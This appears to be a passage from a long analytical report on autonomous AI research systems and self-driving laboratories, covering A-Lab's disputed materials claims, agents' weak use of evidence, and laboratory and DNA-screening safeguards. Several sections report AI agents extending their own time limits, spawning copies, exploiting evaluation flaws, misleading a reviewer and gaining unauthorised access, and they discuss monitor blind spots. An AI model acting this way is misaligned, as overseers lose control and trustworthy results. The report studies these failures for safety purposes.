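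The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had one attempt each, while the agents could learn from around 150. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved on the untrained model and passed a check that the model had kept its other abilities. The researchers might have fixed some of these ideas if they could have seen the results and tried again.

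Choosing the best of 150 scores also makes the winner look better than it is, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about one point, the highest score would be around 2.6 points too high.

The check on other abilities was also loose. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, although Anthropic's summary says that the methods worked without degrading the models' capabilities. These drops passed the check because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of them might be chance, but if the ten results were independent, the probability of all ten falling by chance would be about 1 in 1,000. More likely, the methods made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

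In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The answer was a set of about 2,400 training examples, but training on them changes a system that will itself act. Someone still has to decide whether to deploy the retrained model.

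The three systems differ in who sets the standard and what happens before the code runs:

| | The AI Scientist | AlphaEvolve | Anthropic's research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People supply | A broad topic | The problem, a first program, the evaluator | The failure, the benchmarks, the rules |
| The system chooses | The question, experiments and measurements | The program | The training method and data |
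| Judge of success | Mostly language models | A fixed evaluator | A separate evaluator, plus a hidden test |
| Check before code runs | None on individual programs | The code has to compile | A language model approves the code |

Anthropic's arrangement restores some of the gap between answer and intervention that disappears when code runs immediately. But no human makes the decision, and the monitor is the same model as the researchers, so they may share blind spots.

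### Actions the task did not call for

The AI Scientist (2024) reports that its system sometimes changed the conditions of its own runs. When an experiment took longer than the time limit, the system in some cases tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, its program kept launching new copies of itself until a person stepped in. In a third, it saved nearly a terabyte of data.

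The problem in these cases was permissions. People intended the time limit as a condition the experiment had to meet, but the system could edit the code, including the limit, so the limit did little to constrain it. Storage use is just as poorly constrained if nothing outside the program caps it.

The extra time is harder to classify as one kind of novelty or another. If the limit really held, a longer run was outside the action space and would have been a new means. If the limit was only a number in a file that the system could change, longer runs were available from the start, and the developers' list of what it could do was wrong. In either case, nobody had authorised the extra time.

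The same freedom sometimes helped. The developers had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one type of experiment, and the system fixed this in every run that produced a paper. Like AutoDNA capping its tubes, this was an unrequested step that people welcomed. The system's handling of the folder differs from its handling of the time limit mainly in that the developers would have approved it if asked.

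Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, from February 2025, wrote kernels, small programs that do heavy calculations on graphics processors. Sakana announced that some were 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that some of these results were bogus. An outside user had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels skip the check for correct answers. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* adds that another user measured a threefold slowdown where the company had claimed a speedup.

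This kind of scoring flaw does much more harm in a search than in a single test. The published archive contains about 30,000 kernels. If only one in 1,000 benefited from such a flaw, about 30 kernels would rise to the top of the ranking, because a program that skips the work can appear faster than any program that does it.

Sakana AI's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), found false speedups of 50 to 120 times from code that exploited loopholes in a widely used benchmark, and introduced a stricter benchmark. Others now check the old results before using them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems and, if it appeared to exploit the test, rejected it and tried the next fastest.

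The CUDA system gained this credit just by submitting programs, which people had allowed it to do. A fixed evaluator like AlphaEvolve's prevents a system from rewriting the test, but it doesn't help if the test is already wrong. Even a perfect test of speed and correctness would not have stopped The AI Scientist from filling a disk.

In 2026, Anthropic and other AI companies reported more serious cases in which agents in security tests had gained access to outside organisations' systems without authorisation.

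### Ordinary faults or chosen means?

One reply is that these are ordinary software faults, and that words like "cheating" describe a bug as if it were a decision. Programmers often write runaway programs and fill disks by accident. Kowatek reports that Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, attributed the CUDA result to a subtle error in the code.

This is partly right. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of coding agents, defines reward hacking as optimising the reward signal at the expense of what the designer intended. That definition doesn't require a plan, so a system can hack its reward just by selecting whatever scores highest. For example, if the camera in the colour-matching laboratory froze on a picture of a perfect green, an optimiser would record a perfect score for whatever it had just mixed, without any intent to deceive.

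But some systems do more than stumble on a flaw. A language-model agent can read a rule, work out that the rule stands between it and a better score, and look for a way round. I would be wrong to assume this from the outcome alone, so the two explanations need different predictions:

| Comparison | Ordinary fault | Chosen means |
|---|---|---|
| Relax the limit that the action got round | About as common as before | Much rarer |
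| Block the route it used | The problem stops | The system tries another route |
| State clearly that the action is forbidden | No change | It stops, or the system disguises it |
| Read what the model wrote beforehand | No sign of a plan | A reason for doing it |

Each comparison needs many runs, because a single run may go either way by chance. In evolutionary search, selection also favours programs that get round a limit, even if no model ever considered the limit. So it helps to look at programs the model wrote before it had seen any scores.

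Hidden tests are of limited use here. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of runs in which agents could see one set of tasks while the researchers held back another. A gap between scores on the two sets shows that the visible score is misleading, but the gap can arise by accident as easily as by intent.

The August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner has some of the clearest written evidence of agents cheating. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent tested the same model again, hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it made training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some cases fit more than one group). None of the 39 became a reported result.

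The agents chose these means in the ordinary sense of the word, because they wrote down what they were doing and why. Most of the means involved no new access, only permitted operations used for a purpose the rules excluded. The monitor could catch them partly because the agents reasoned so openly, and Anthropic warns that future models may not.

Written reasoning can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic at first judged its 2026 security incidents closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It later re-ran the models from partway through the records, with altered evidence about their situation. One model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. Another went ahead far less often when clues suggested it had no authorisation. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying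 on, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed.

People had also set up the test environment incorrectly in those incidents. Such an error can make possible an action that a model then chooses to take, so finding the error doesn't establish what the model did.

By these standards, the runaway copies and the full disk at Sakana AI look like faults, because they didn't help the experiments and a hurried programmer could have caused either. The CUDA result is consistent with an accident that selection preserved, although the scores alone can't rule out something more deliberate. The attempts to extend the time limit look more like a chosen means to an end, because they came in response to an obstacle and would have removed it. A good test would be to run the same experiments with two-hour and twenty-hour limits and count how often the system tries to change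 each.

The developers knew the extra time was unauthorised without that result, but they would need it to predict what the system would do after they locked the file. If the cause was a fault, locking the file should be enough, but if the system was looking for more time, it may look elsewhere.

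## Interpreting the results

A single misreading can spread through a closed loop, because the software uses it to choose the next experiment. Suppose a warm lamp makes every mixture in the colour-matching laboratory look slightly yellower to the camera than it is. The software then uses less yellow, and after a few rounds it reports a perfect green when the mixture is too blue. Running more experiments doesn't help, because the camera photographs every mixture under the same lamp.

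Occasional random errors do less harm than errors with a constant cause. SAMPLE, the protein laboratory, twice recorded a heat tolerance for an inactive enzyme and still recovered. An error with a constant cause recurs when the experiment is repeated, so the repeat looks like confirmation. King lists the automation of error among the dangers of AI scientists.

Interpreting results normally produces only an answer, such as "this powder is mostly the target compound". The best-documented examples come from A-Lab, whose results other chemists have re-examined compound by compound.

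### Where A-Lab's targets and recipes came from

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to use A-Lab to make compounds that existed only as computer predictions.

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. To judge whether a predicted compound is stable, researchers compare its energy with that of its competitors:

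stability = energy of the compound − lowest energy of any mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition

A negative value means the compound should not break down into the others, at least at absolute zero. The team accepted compounds that were stable or very nearly stable, then narrowed the list.

1. It kept compounds that the database marked "theoretical", meaning that they were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a large catalogue of known crystals.
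2. It removed radioactive, toxic, very rare and awkward materials.
3. It removed compositions that appeared in a reference handbook or in a collection of syntheses that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. This left 432 candidates.
4. It removed those that calculations predicted would react with air, which left 146.
5. It chose the ones whose starting powders were easy to get. There were 58 in the original paper and 57 after a later correction.

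For each target, one model searched 33,343 published procedures for similar materials and selected the starting powders used to make them. Another model proposed a temperature. A-Lab tried up to five of these recipes, and if none produced a powder that was more than half target material, an active-learning program took over.

That program is based on the assumption that powders react two at a time. Sometimes two of them form a very stable intermediate, and the last step to the target then releases so little energy that it hardly happens. With the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, one route left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom for the last step. The program found a route that left 77 millielectronvolts by going through a different intermediate, and the yield rose by about 70%.

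All these recipes were new settings for a fixed procedure, in which the software chose the powders and temperatures. It could not grind a sample again halfway through or heat it for longer, although chemists routinely do both.

### From powder to verdict

Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, dried the paste and heated it in one of four furnaces, holding it at the chosen temperature for four hours. Other robot arms ground the cooled product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer for an eight-minute scan. People refilled the powders, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with hardware faults.

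X-ray diffraction measures the spacing between layers of atoms. X-rays that bounce off successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, which follow Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The result is a graph with a peak for each spacing that reflects strongly. Diffractometers plot 2θ, so a peak "at 20°" has a θ of 10°. A powder that contains several compounds gives all their patterns on top of one another.

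A-Lab read these graphs in two stages. For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the predicted target and of known compounds with the same elements. A hundred versions of the network, each with a random half of its connections switched off, then predicted what was in the sample. The confidence in a compound was its share of the predictions.

The second stage was Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern a proposed crystal structure would produce, then adjusts details such as layer spacing and grain size until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Another program did this automatically and estimated how much of each compound the powder contained.

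Both stages compare the data with structures on a list. If the powder contains something that isn't on the list, they may choose the closest entry instead. Adam had a similar weakness when its model of yeast couldn't represent control by kinases.

A-Lab's interpretations of its results affected its later experiments in two ways. Once the software reported that a target made up most of a powder, A-Lab stopped working on that target, so it ran no further experiments that might have exposed a false success. The software also stored every apparent reaction between two powders, 88 in all, and skipped recipes whose outcome it could infer from them. This could remove up to 80% of the possible recipes for a target, but if the software misidentified an intermediate, it could rule out a good recipe without trying it.

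After 17 days, the team reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. People then reground and reheated some of the failed samples by hand, which added two more.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

The dispute over these results is mostly about where atoms sit. A crystal is a pattern that repeats in three dimensions, like floor tiles in two. A tiler can lay equal numbers of black and white tiles in a grid, either alternating the colours or placing them at random. The grid is the same either way, but only the alternating floor has a repeating colour pattern.

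In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two or more elements share a set of positions at random. The usual calculations work with whole atoms and cannot easily represent a position that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. But a furnace may produce the disordered version of the same compound.

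In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues give the example of Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that people helped to make. In the predicted crystal, layers containing both magnesium and nickel alternate with layers containing only magnesium, so the pattern repeats every two layers, or 4.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With X-rays of 1.54 ångströms, a common laboratory wavelength, Bragg's law gives a peak at about 21.1°. If the metals are disordered, every layer is the same on average, so reflections from neighbouring layers cancel at that angle and the peak disappears.

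The measured pattern has no such peak. It looks like a solid solution of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a disordered mixture that chemists have studied for years. The size of the repeating unit even gives the proportions. It is 4.2140 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide, 4.1718 in pure nickel oxide and 4.2031 in the sample, so the share of nickel is about

(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) = 0.26

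The target needs 0.25. The powder therefore had very nearly the right composition, but there was no sign of the predicted arrangement.

Other cases are harder because X-rays scatter from electrons. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so a crystal in which they alternate gives almost the same pattern as one in which they are mixed.

### The reanalysis

Leslie Schoop at Princeton, Robert Palgrave at University College London and their colleagues went through all 43 compounds. In 36 of them, A-Lab had reported the target as more than half of the powder. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of these problems in 35 of the 36:

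| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound was already in the crystal catalogue | 3 |

Chemists who reexamined A-Lab's results concluded that it had correctly made three of its 58 targets, and that other groups had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Five of these compounds contain lead and antimony and belong to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used.

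The only one of the 43 without a significant problem was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound whose yield the active-learning program had improved. So the closed loop probably worked in that case, even though the compound wasn't a discovery.

Leeman and colleagues' main criticism is that A-Lab looked for evidence of the target without seriously testing whether known compounds could explain the same data. Probability theory shows why that matters. If D is the measured pattern, then

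odds after = odds before × P(D | new compound) / P(D | known compound)

Suppose a chemist initially thinks the odds that a sample is a new ordered compound rather than a known disordered one are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If both compounds would produce the same pattern, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%, however good the fit. If the pattern includes a peak that is ten times as likely with the new compound, the odds become 10 to 4, a probability of 71%.

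In at least one case, A-Lab's scans could not show whether a compound was ordered. An ordered magnesium copper vanadate would produce an extra peak at 9.3°, but the people who set the scan range started it at 10°, so better software would not have helped. In another case, peaks that A-Lab's fit left unexplained match chromium oxide, which suggests that the chromium never entered the compound that was supposed to contain it.

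The reanalysis has limits too. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim that their own fits are definitive. For several phosphates, they say only that the data can't show whether the predicted compound formed. Their count of three includes only the compounds that the evidence supports, so A-Lab may have made more.

### The reply and the correction

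Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 to an early version of the criticism. He supplied more data that he said confirmed the compounds. He also accepted that a human could refine the X-ray data better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

This reply is reasonable for the robots, which ran for 17 days with little help. It is weaker for the claim of new materials, because whether that claim is true doesn't depend on who analysed the data.

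In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "novel" was meant to describe materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They changed "novel materials" to "inorganic materials" in the title of the original paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. They also removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data, and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They upheld 36, which are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues counted, and judged four inconclusive. Reviewers examined the new analysis.

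The two groups still give very different totals:

| | Leeman and colleagues | Szymanski and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Does a disordered version of the target count? | No | Yes, if the composition and basic structure match |
| Targets made | 3 of 58 | 36 of 57 |
| Materials new to science | None | No longer claimed |

Much of the gap comes from the first row. For Mg₃NiO₄, both groups agree on roughly what is in the powder but disagree about whether to call it the target. The groups also dispute the evidence. Szymanski and colleagues say that in all 36 cases they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target, while Leeman and colleagues found that known compounds could explain many of the same patterns.

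The stricter definition is better for testing predictions. Disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic behaviour, so someone who chose a target for its calculated properties might get a powder that lacks them. It also seems too generous to count a prediction as confirmed after replacing the predicted structure with one that fits.

Little of A-Lab's success came from closing the loop. By the corrected count, 30 of the 36 targets it made came from recipes in the literature and six from active learning. A target's calculated stability didn't clearly predict whether A-Lab could make it.

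### The same problem without a robot

People make these mistakes too. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted metallic compounds by melting the ingredients in an electric arc. They counted an attempt as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three of the 34 succeeded. A fourth formed a new ordered structure, but not the predicted one.

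Ten targets formed disordered versions. An existing program that uses only the chemical formula gave a probability of disorder above 50% for nine of these, and no more than 20% for any target that formed a predicted structure. A laboratory like A-Lab could run such a program before heating anything. It would miss some failures, because several targets with a low probability of disorder separated into other compounds.

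In a later, more thorough search of the literature, the team found that three of the 34 targets were already known. One of them, YSnCu, was in the crystal catalogue even though the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical". A-Lab had used the same label for its first filter, so even careful analysis of the powder could not have shown that its targets were new.

The choice of targets strongly affects the success rate. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project in which chemists stayed within one well-understood family and made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in the predicted structure, and another in which none of 15 candidates formed. A success rate of 63% or 5% therefore partly reflects which targets were chosen, and comparing two laboratories would require giving them the same targets.

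### How language-model agents treat evidence

A-Lab's software judged each pattern by fixed rules. A language-model agent can in principle notice an unexplained peak, think of another explanation and test it, as Leeman and colleagues wanted. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how often agents actually do this.

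They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, each in two kinds of harness. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, mainly require following a known procedure. Others require working out something hidden, such as which ions are in a simulated solution when there is only a limited amount to test.

To study the agent's reasoning, the team had a model label what each step of a run did, such as proposing a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction or changing a belief. The model also marked which steps depended on which. If no later step depended on a result, the agent had collected that evidence and then ignored it.

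| Pattern | Share of runs in which it occurs |
|---|---|
| The agent ignores evidence it has gathered | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and never tests it | 53% |
| The agent never changes a belief | 71% |
| The agent revises a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests support one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures are shares of runs. The first row means that agents ignored at least one result in 68% of runs, not that they ignored 68% of their evidence, and some of the ignored results may not have mattered. The figure was highest, at 82%, in the procedural tasks, where an agent may have little reason to return to a routine reading. It was 60% in the tasks that required working out something hidden, where ignoring a result is harder to justify.

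The 26% is also easy to misread, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise, so even a perfect scientist wouldn't score 100%. It would be more useful to know how often agents revised their hypotheses in runs where the evidence contradicted them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under study, did the labelling. It might misread reasoning like its own, or miss a revision that an agent didn't announce. Two human experts also annotated runs, and their annotations support a related finding that agents are worse at checking results than at retrieving information or carrying out steps.

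All three models are now old, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from failed runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, on two sets of simulated problems about physical laws and enzyme reactions. In roughly a quarter of the failures categorised, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept it. In others, it made claims that its own data didn't support, or considered too few explanations. The quarter is a share of failures rather than of all runs, so it can't show whether newer models ignore evidence less often than older ones did.

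### Can better software around the model fix this?

Ríos-García and colleagues think it can't. Of the variation in success that their statistical analysis could account for, the model's reasoning ability explained 41.4% and the choice of harness explained 1.5%. Giving agents the opening steps of a successful earlier run helped with procedural tasks, but in the harder domains agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

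Yu and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a harness called EpiCompass, which records every hypothesis and marks each experiment as supporting it, conflicting with it or neutral. After each new result, the software rechecks all the stored hypotheses against all the data. The agent must review the whole record before submitting an answer, and it may then run more experiments or change its answer.

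With three models, EpiCompass beat the other harnesses on all three sets of problems. On the enzyme problems, its accuracy was up to 21% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative's. It also reduced unsupported claims and failures to revise.

The two findings are compatible. Ríos-García and colleagues compared two general-purpose harnesses, neither built to make an agent confront conflicting evidence, so their 1.5% figure is weak evidence about a harness designed for that purpose. But Yu and colleagues used simulated problems in which software can recheck every hypothesis against every result. It is much harder to automate the judgment that a small unexplained peak at 30° undermines a claim about a powder.

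### When experts check the conclusions

Agents can go wrong in more ways when they work on real research questions. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both case studies. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Yu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agents can stick to an initial hypothesis when other explanations look better.

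Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may judge a machine harshly when it answers their own question differently. Still, these agents could build and run the experiments but didn't reach conclusions the experts accepted, and those two abilities are easy to confuse when reading a finished paper.

Kosmos, a 2025 system from the company Edison Scientific, reads papers and analyses data that people supply, then writes a report. Mitchener and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had independent scientists check 102 statements from three of its reports:

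| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least reliable at interpretation, where more than four in ten statements were wrong or unsupported. Overall, 79.4% of its statements were right, but a conclusion often depends on several of them. If a conclusion depends on three statements, each with an independent 79.4% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 50%.

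### A test for a claimed discovery

A reader who can't repeat the work can still ask for three things before accepting that a loop has discovered something.

**An independent measurement** should use a method that doesn't share the first method's weakness. Scanning the same powder again would repeat A-Lab's difficulty with tin and antimony. Measuring which elements a sample contains, as chemists often do, would help with the compound that may have lacked chromium, if the sample was pure enough. It wouldn't help with Mg₃NiO₄, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions. So the result of the measurement has to depend on whether the claim is true. SAMPLE's builders made such a check when they re-tested its best enzymes by standard methods.

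The report should include the most plausible boring explanation for the result and the observation that counts against it. For a supposedly new compound, the explanation is usually that it is a known compound or a mixture of known ones. For a program that scores well, it may be that the training and test data overlap, as in The AI Scientist's workshop paper. It is better to write this alternative explanation down before seeing the results, because almost any result can look like support afterwards. An agent can draft it, but someone who knows the field should check it.

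**A record of what was discarded.** A loop that tries many things will sometimes succeed by mistake. A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about six per target. Suppose its software wrongly reported the target in 5% of samples, independently each time. For a target that never formed, the chance of at least one false success in six attempts would be

1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%

A reader who saw only the successful attempt would think the risk was 5%. In practice, the same confusion would probably recur with the same target, so some targets would be at much higher risk than others.

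To its credit, the A-Lab team published the outcome of every recipe and the X-ray fits behind its successes, which is why other chemists could find the errors within weeks. If the team had published less, its claim of 41 discoveries might have gone unchallenged for much longer.

Requiring a loop to pass this test before every new experiment would remove most of the benefit of automation. The loop can instead treat each interpretation as provisional and keep track of what depends on it. If chemists later find that A-Lab misidentified an intermediate, the software should be able to list every recipe it skipped for that reason and put them back in the queue.

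## Limiting what a laboratory loop may do

A recipe that A-Lab's software wrongly skipped can go back in the queue, but nobody can take back a burst tube or a cloud of toxic gas. A laboratory therefore needs safeguards that act before the machines do, or at least while they run. An experiment can meet seven kinds, roughly in this order:

| Safeguard | How it works | What it can stop | What it misses |
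|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted materials and operations | People leave dangerous items off the list | New means | Dangerous uses of what is on the list |
| Validation of the design | Software rejects malformed or unlisted requests | New means, settings outside the permitted range | Dangerous products of listed reagents |
| Hazard and DNA screening | Software or people compare the plan with known dangers | Known dangerous settings, procedures and sequences | Dangers unlike the known ones |
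| Rehearsal | The plan first runs in a simulated laboratory | New procedures that collide, overflow or omit a step | Chemistry and biology that the simulator lacks |
| Human approval | A person reads the plan and decides | Any kind of novelty the reviewer understands | Whatever the reviewer doesn't notice |
| Interlocks | Equipment blocks an unsafe physical state | Any kind of novelty, for quantities that sensors measure | Dangers that no sensor measures |
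| Records | A log shows who allowed what | Nothing at the time, but possibly a repeat | The first accident |

Two papers explain why a laboratory needs several of these limits. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the literature on self-driving laboratories treats safety as a property of software, hardware, materials, people and procedures together, not of the language model alone. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed framework of safeguards, calls the central problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", meaning that a correctly written command can still be dangerous to carry out. It also describes failures that spread, as when a faulty sensor causes the planning software to send a harmful command. *Safe-SDL* supports its design with an analysis of existing laboratory software, not a field test, so it is more useful for identifying possible failures than for estimating how often they occur.

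### Permitted materials and valid designs

*Safe-SDL* writes the region in which a laboratory may operate as a set of limits:

cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every limit i

where x is the state of the laboratory, including its temperatures, pressures, stocks and the positions of its robot arms. If nothing may get hotter than 80 °C, c can be the temperature minus 80. A plan to heat a tube to 75 °C gives −5 and passes, while 85 °C gives 5 and fails. Other limits can specify which chemicals must not meet or which step has to come first, but somebody has to know about the danger to write the limit.

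Chen and colleagues describe a practical agent as one that controls the probability or frequency of violations. Even at a rate of 1%, a campaign of 1,000 experiments would have about ten violations, so people have to decide which limits an optimiser may occasionally break and which it must never break.

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, counted what validation caught on a real instrument. People had prepared 28 small reactions to find a good way of making a dye. Of these, 24 tested six oxidants at four amounts each, and four were controls. An agent running Claude Opus 5 chose the order of analysis and interpreted the results. It could use only approved methods, and software checked each request before it reached the instrument.

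The agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. Six were repeats, such as a request to queue a sample already in the queue. Two tried to create a campaign that already existed, two came while another session was using the instrument, and one came when the queue was full. The remaining call tried to run a sample before a researcher had switched the agent on. After that refusal, the agent posted its request for the researcher to review.

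These checks prevented wasted runs and one unauthorised run, but they couldn't have caught a chemical hazard. Liu and colleagues describe them as operational rather than chemical. Similarly, a schema like the one for GPT-5's plates can block an unlisted reagent, but it can block a dangerous mixture of listed reagents only if it has a rule against that mixture.

### How well do models judge laboratory hazards?

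A language model could look for dangers that no rule covers. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios from biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. For each scenario, a model had to list the hazards or predict the result of a particular unsafe action.

GPT-4o did best on the text-only multiple-choice questions, answering 86.55% correctly, but no model reached 70% at listing hazards. On average, the models found 70% of the most common hazards but only 53% of those from improper operation of equipment. The lower score on improper operation is more worrying for a loop that writes its own procedures.

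One scenario involved heating flammable solvents in open containers. GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the risk of fire but left out burns from hot containers and the effects of breathing the vapour. The models tended to focus on the most dramatic danger and neglect others.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest score for listing hazards, 67.85%, partly because it wrote longer lists. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o did better. A laboratory that chose a hazard screen by this score alone might pick the one that flags the most hazards. Adding ChemCrow's chemistry tools made no significant difference, and letting models look up safety documents often made them less accurate.

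Those models date from early 2025 or before. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, many of them newer, on 164 tasks filmed in real laboratories by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The models answered multiple-choice questions about the images, and in a separate test they had to identify the dangers and write a safe plan. For serious hazards, the right plan was to stop and alert someone, or to refuse the task.

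| | Humans | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 92.0% | 76.4% | 77.1% | 74.9% |
| Safety score on open questions | 87.3 | 53.7 | 52.6 | 48.6 |
| Plans that match the experts' | 85.4% | 50.0% | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Serious hazards rated too low | 5.5% | 32.9% | 22.9% | 34.3% |

The gap between people and models is much larger on the open questions than on the multiple-choice ones. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the safety score is higher when answers match categories chosen by human annotators, and the people in the comparison were also trained annotators. The last row is harder to explain this way. If GPT-5.2 were given ten dangerous plans and did as badly as in this test, it would underrate the danger of about three.

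Sun and colleagues also found that the models paid too little attention to transparent glassware. This is a problem for another possible safeguard, investigated in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026), in which a model watches the bench through a camera. The test predates Claude Opus 5, and newer models may well have improved. On present evidence, a model is useful as an extra source of alarms, but the absence of an alarm shouldn't be treated as permission to proceed.

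### Screening DNA orders

SAMPLE's robots could combine 34 gene fragments but would have had to order a 35th from outside. A DNA order therefore gives people outside the laboratory a chance to block a new capability, even if the laboratory's own checks have failed.

Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes how responsible suppliers screen DNA orders. They compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, says screening works when a threat resembles a known one but is less reliable for new designs. This is a serious weakness for AI-designed biology, because a loop may be looking for sequences unlike anything in nature.

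A better screen would assess what a DNA sequence does, although function is much harder to predict than similarity is to measure. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that a US government standard was due to shift from similarity to function on 13 October, but that the promised guidance had not appeared by 2 October.

On 5 November 2026, the US government issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, gives the main requirements:

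- Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids from approved suppliers.
- The same applies to benchtop machines that make DNA.
- The suppliers must verify who their customers are and screen their orders.

The policy replaces voluntary practice and takes effect in stages over 340 days, so the last parts should apply by about October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must carry out much of it. The bioengineer Drew Endy called the change real progress but doubted whether the money would arrive in time. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* lists both deliberate and unintentional misuse among the risks. A loop could order something harmful without anyone intending harm, so checking the customer's intentions is not enough.

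The policy covers only federally funded science. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend screening further. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill from January that would require gene-synthesis companies to screen all orders and customers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking for such a legal requirement, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses parallel initiatives in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers.

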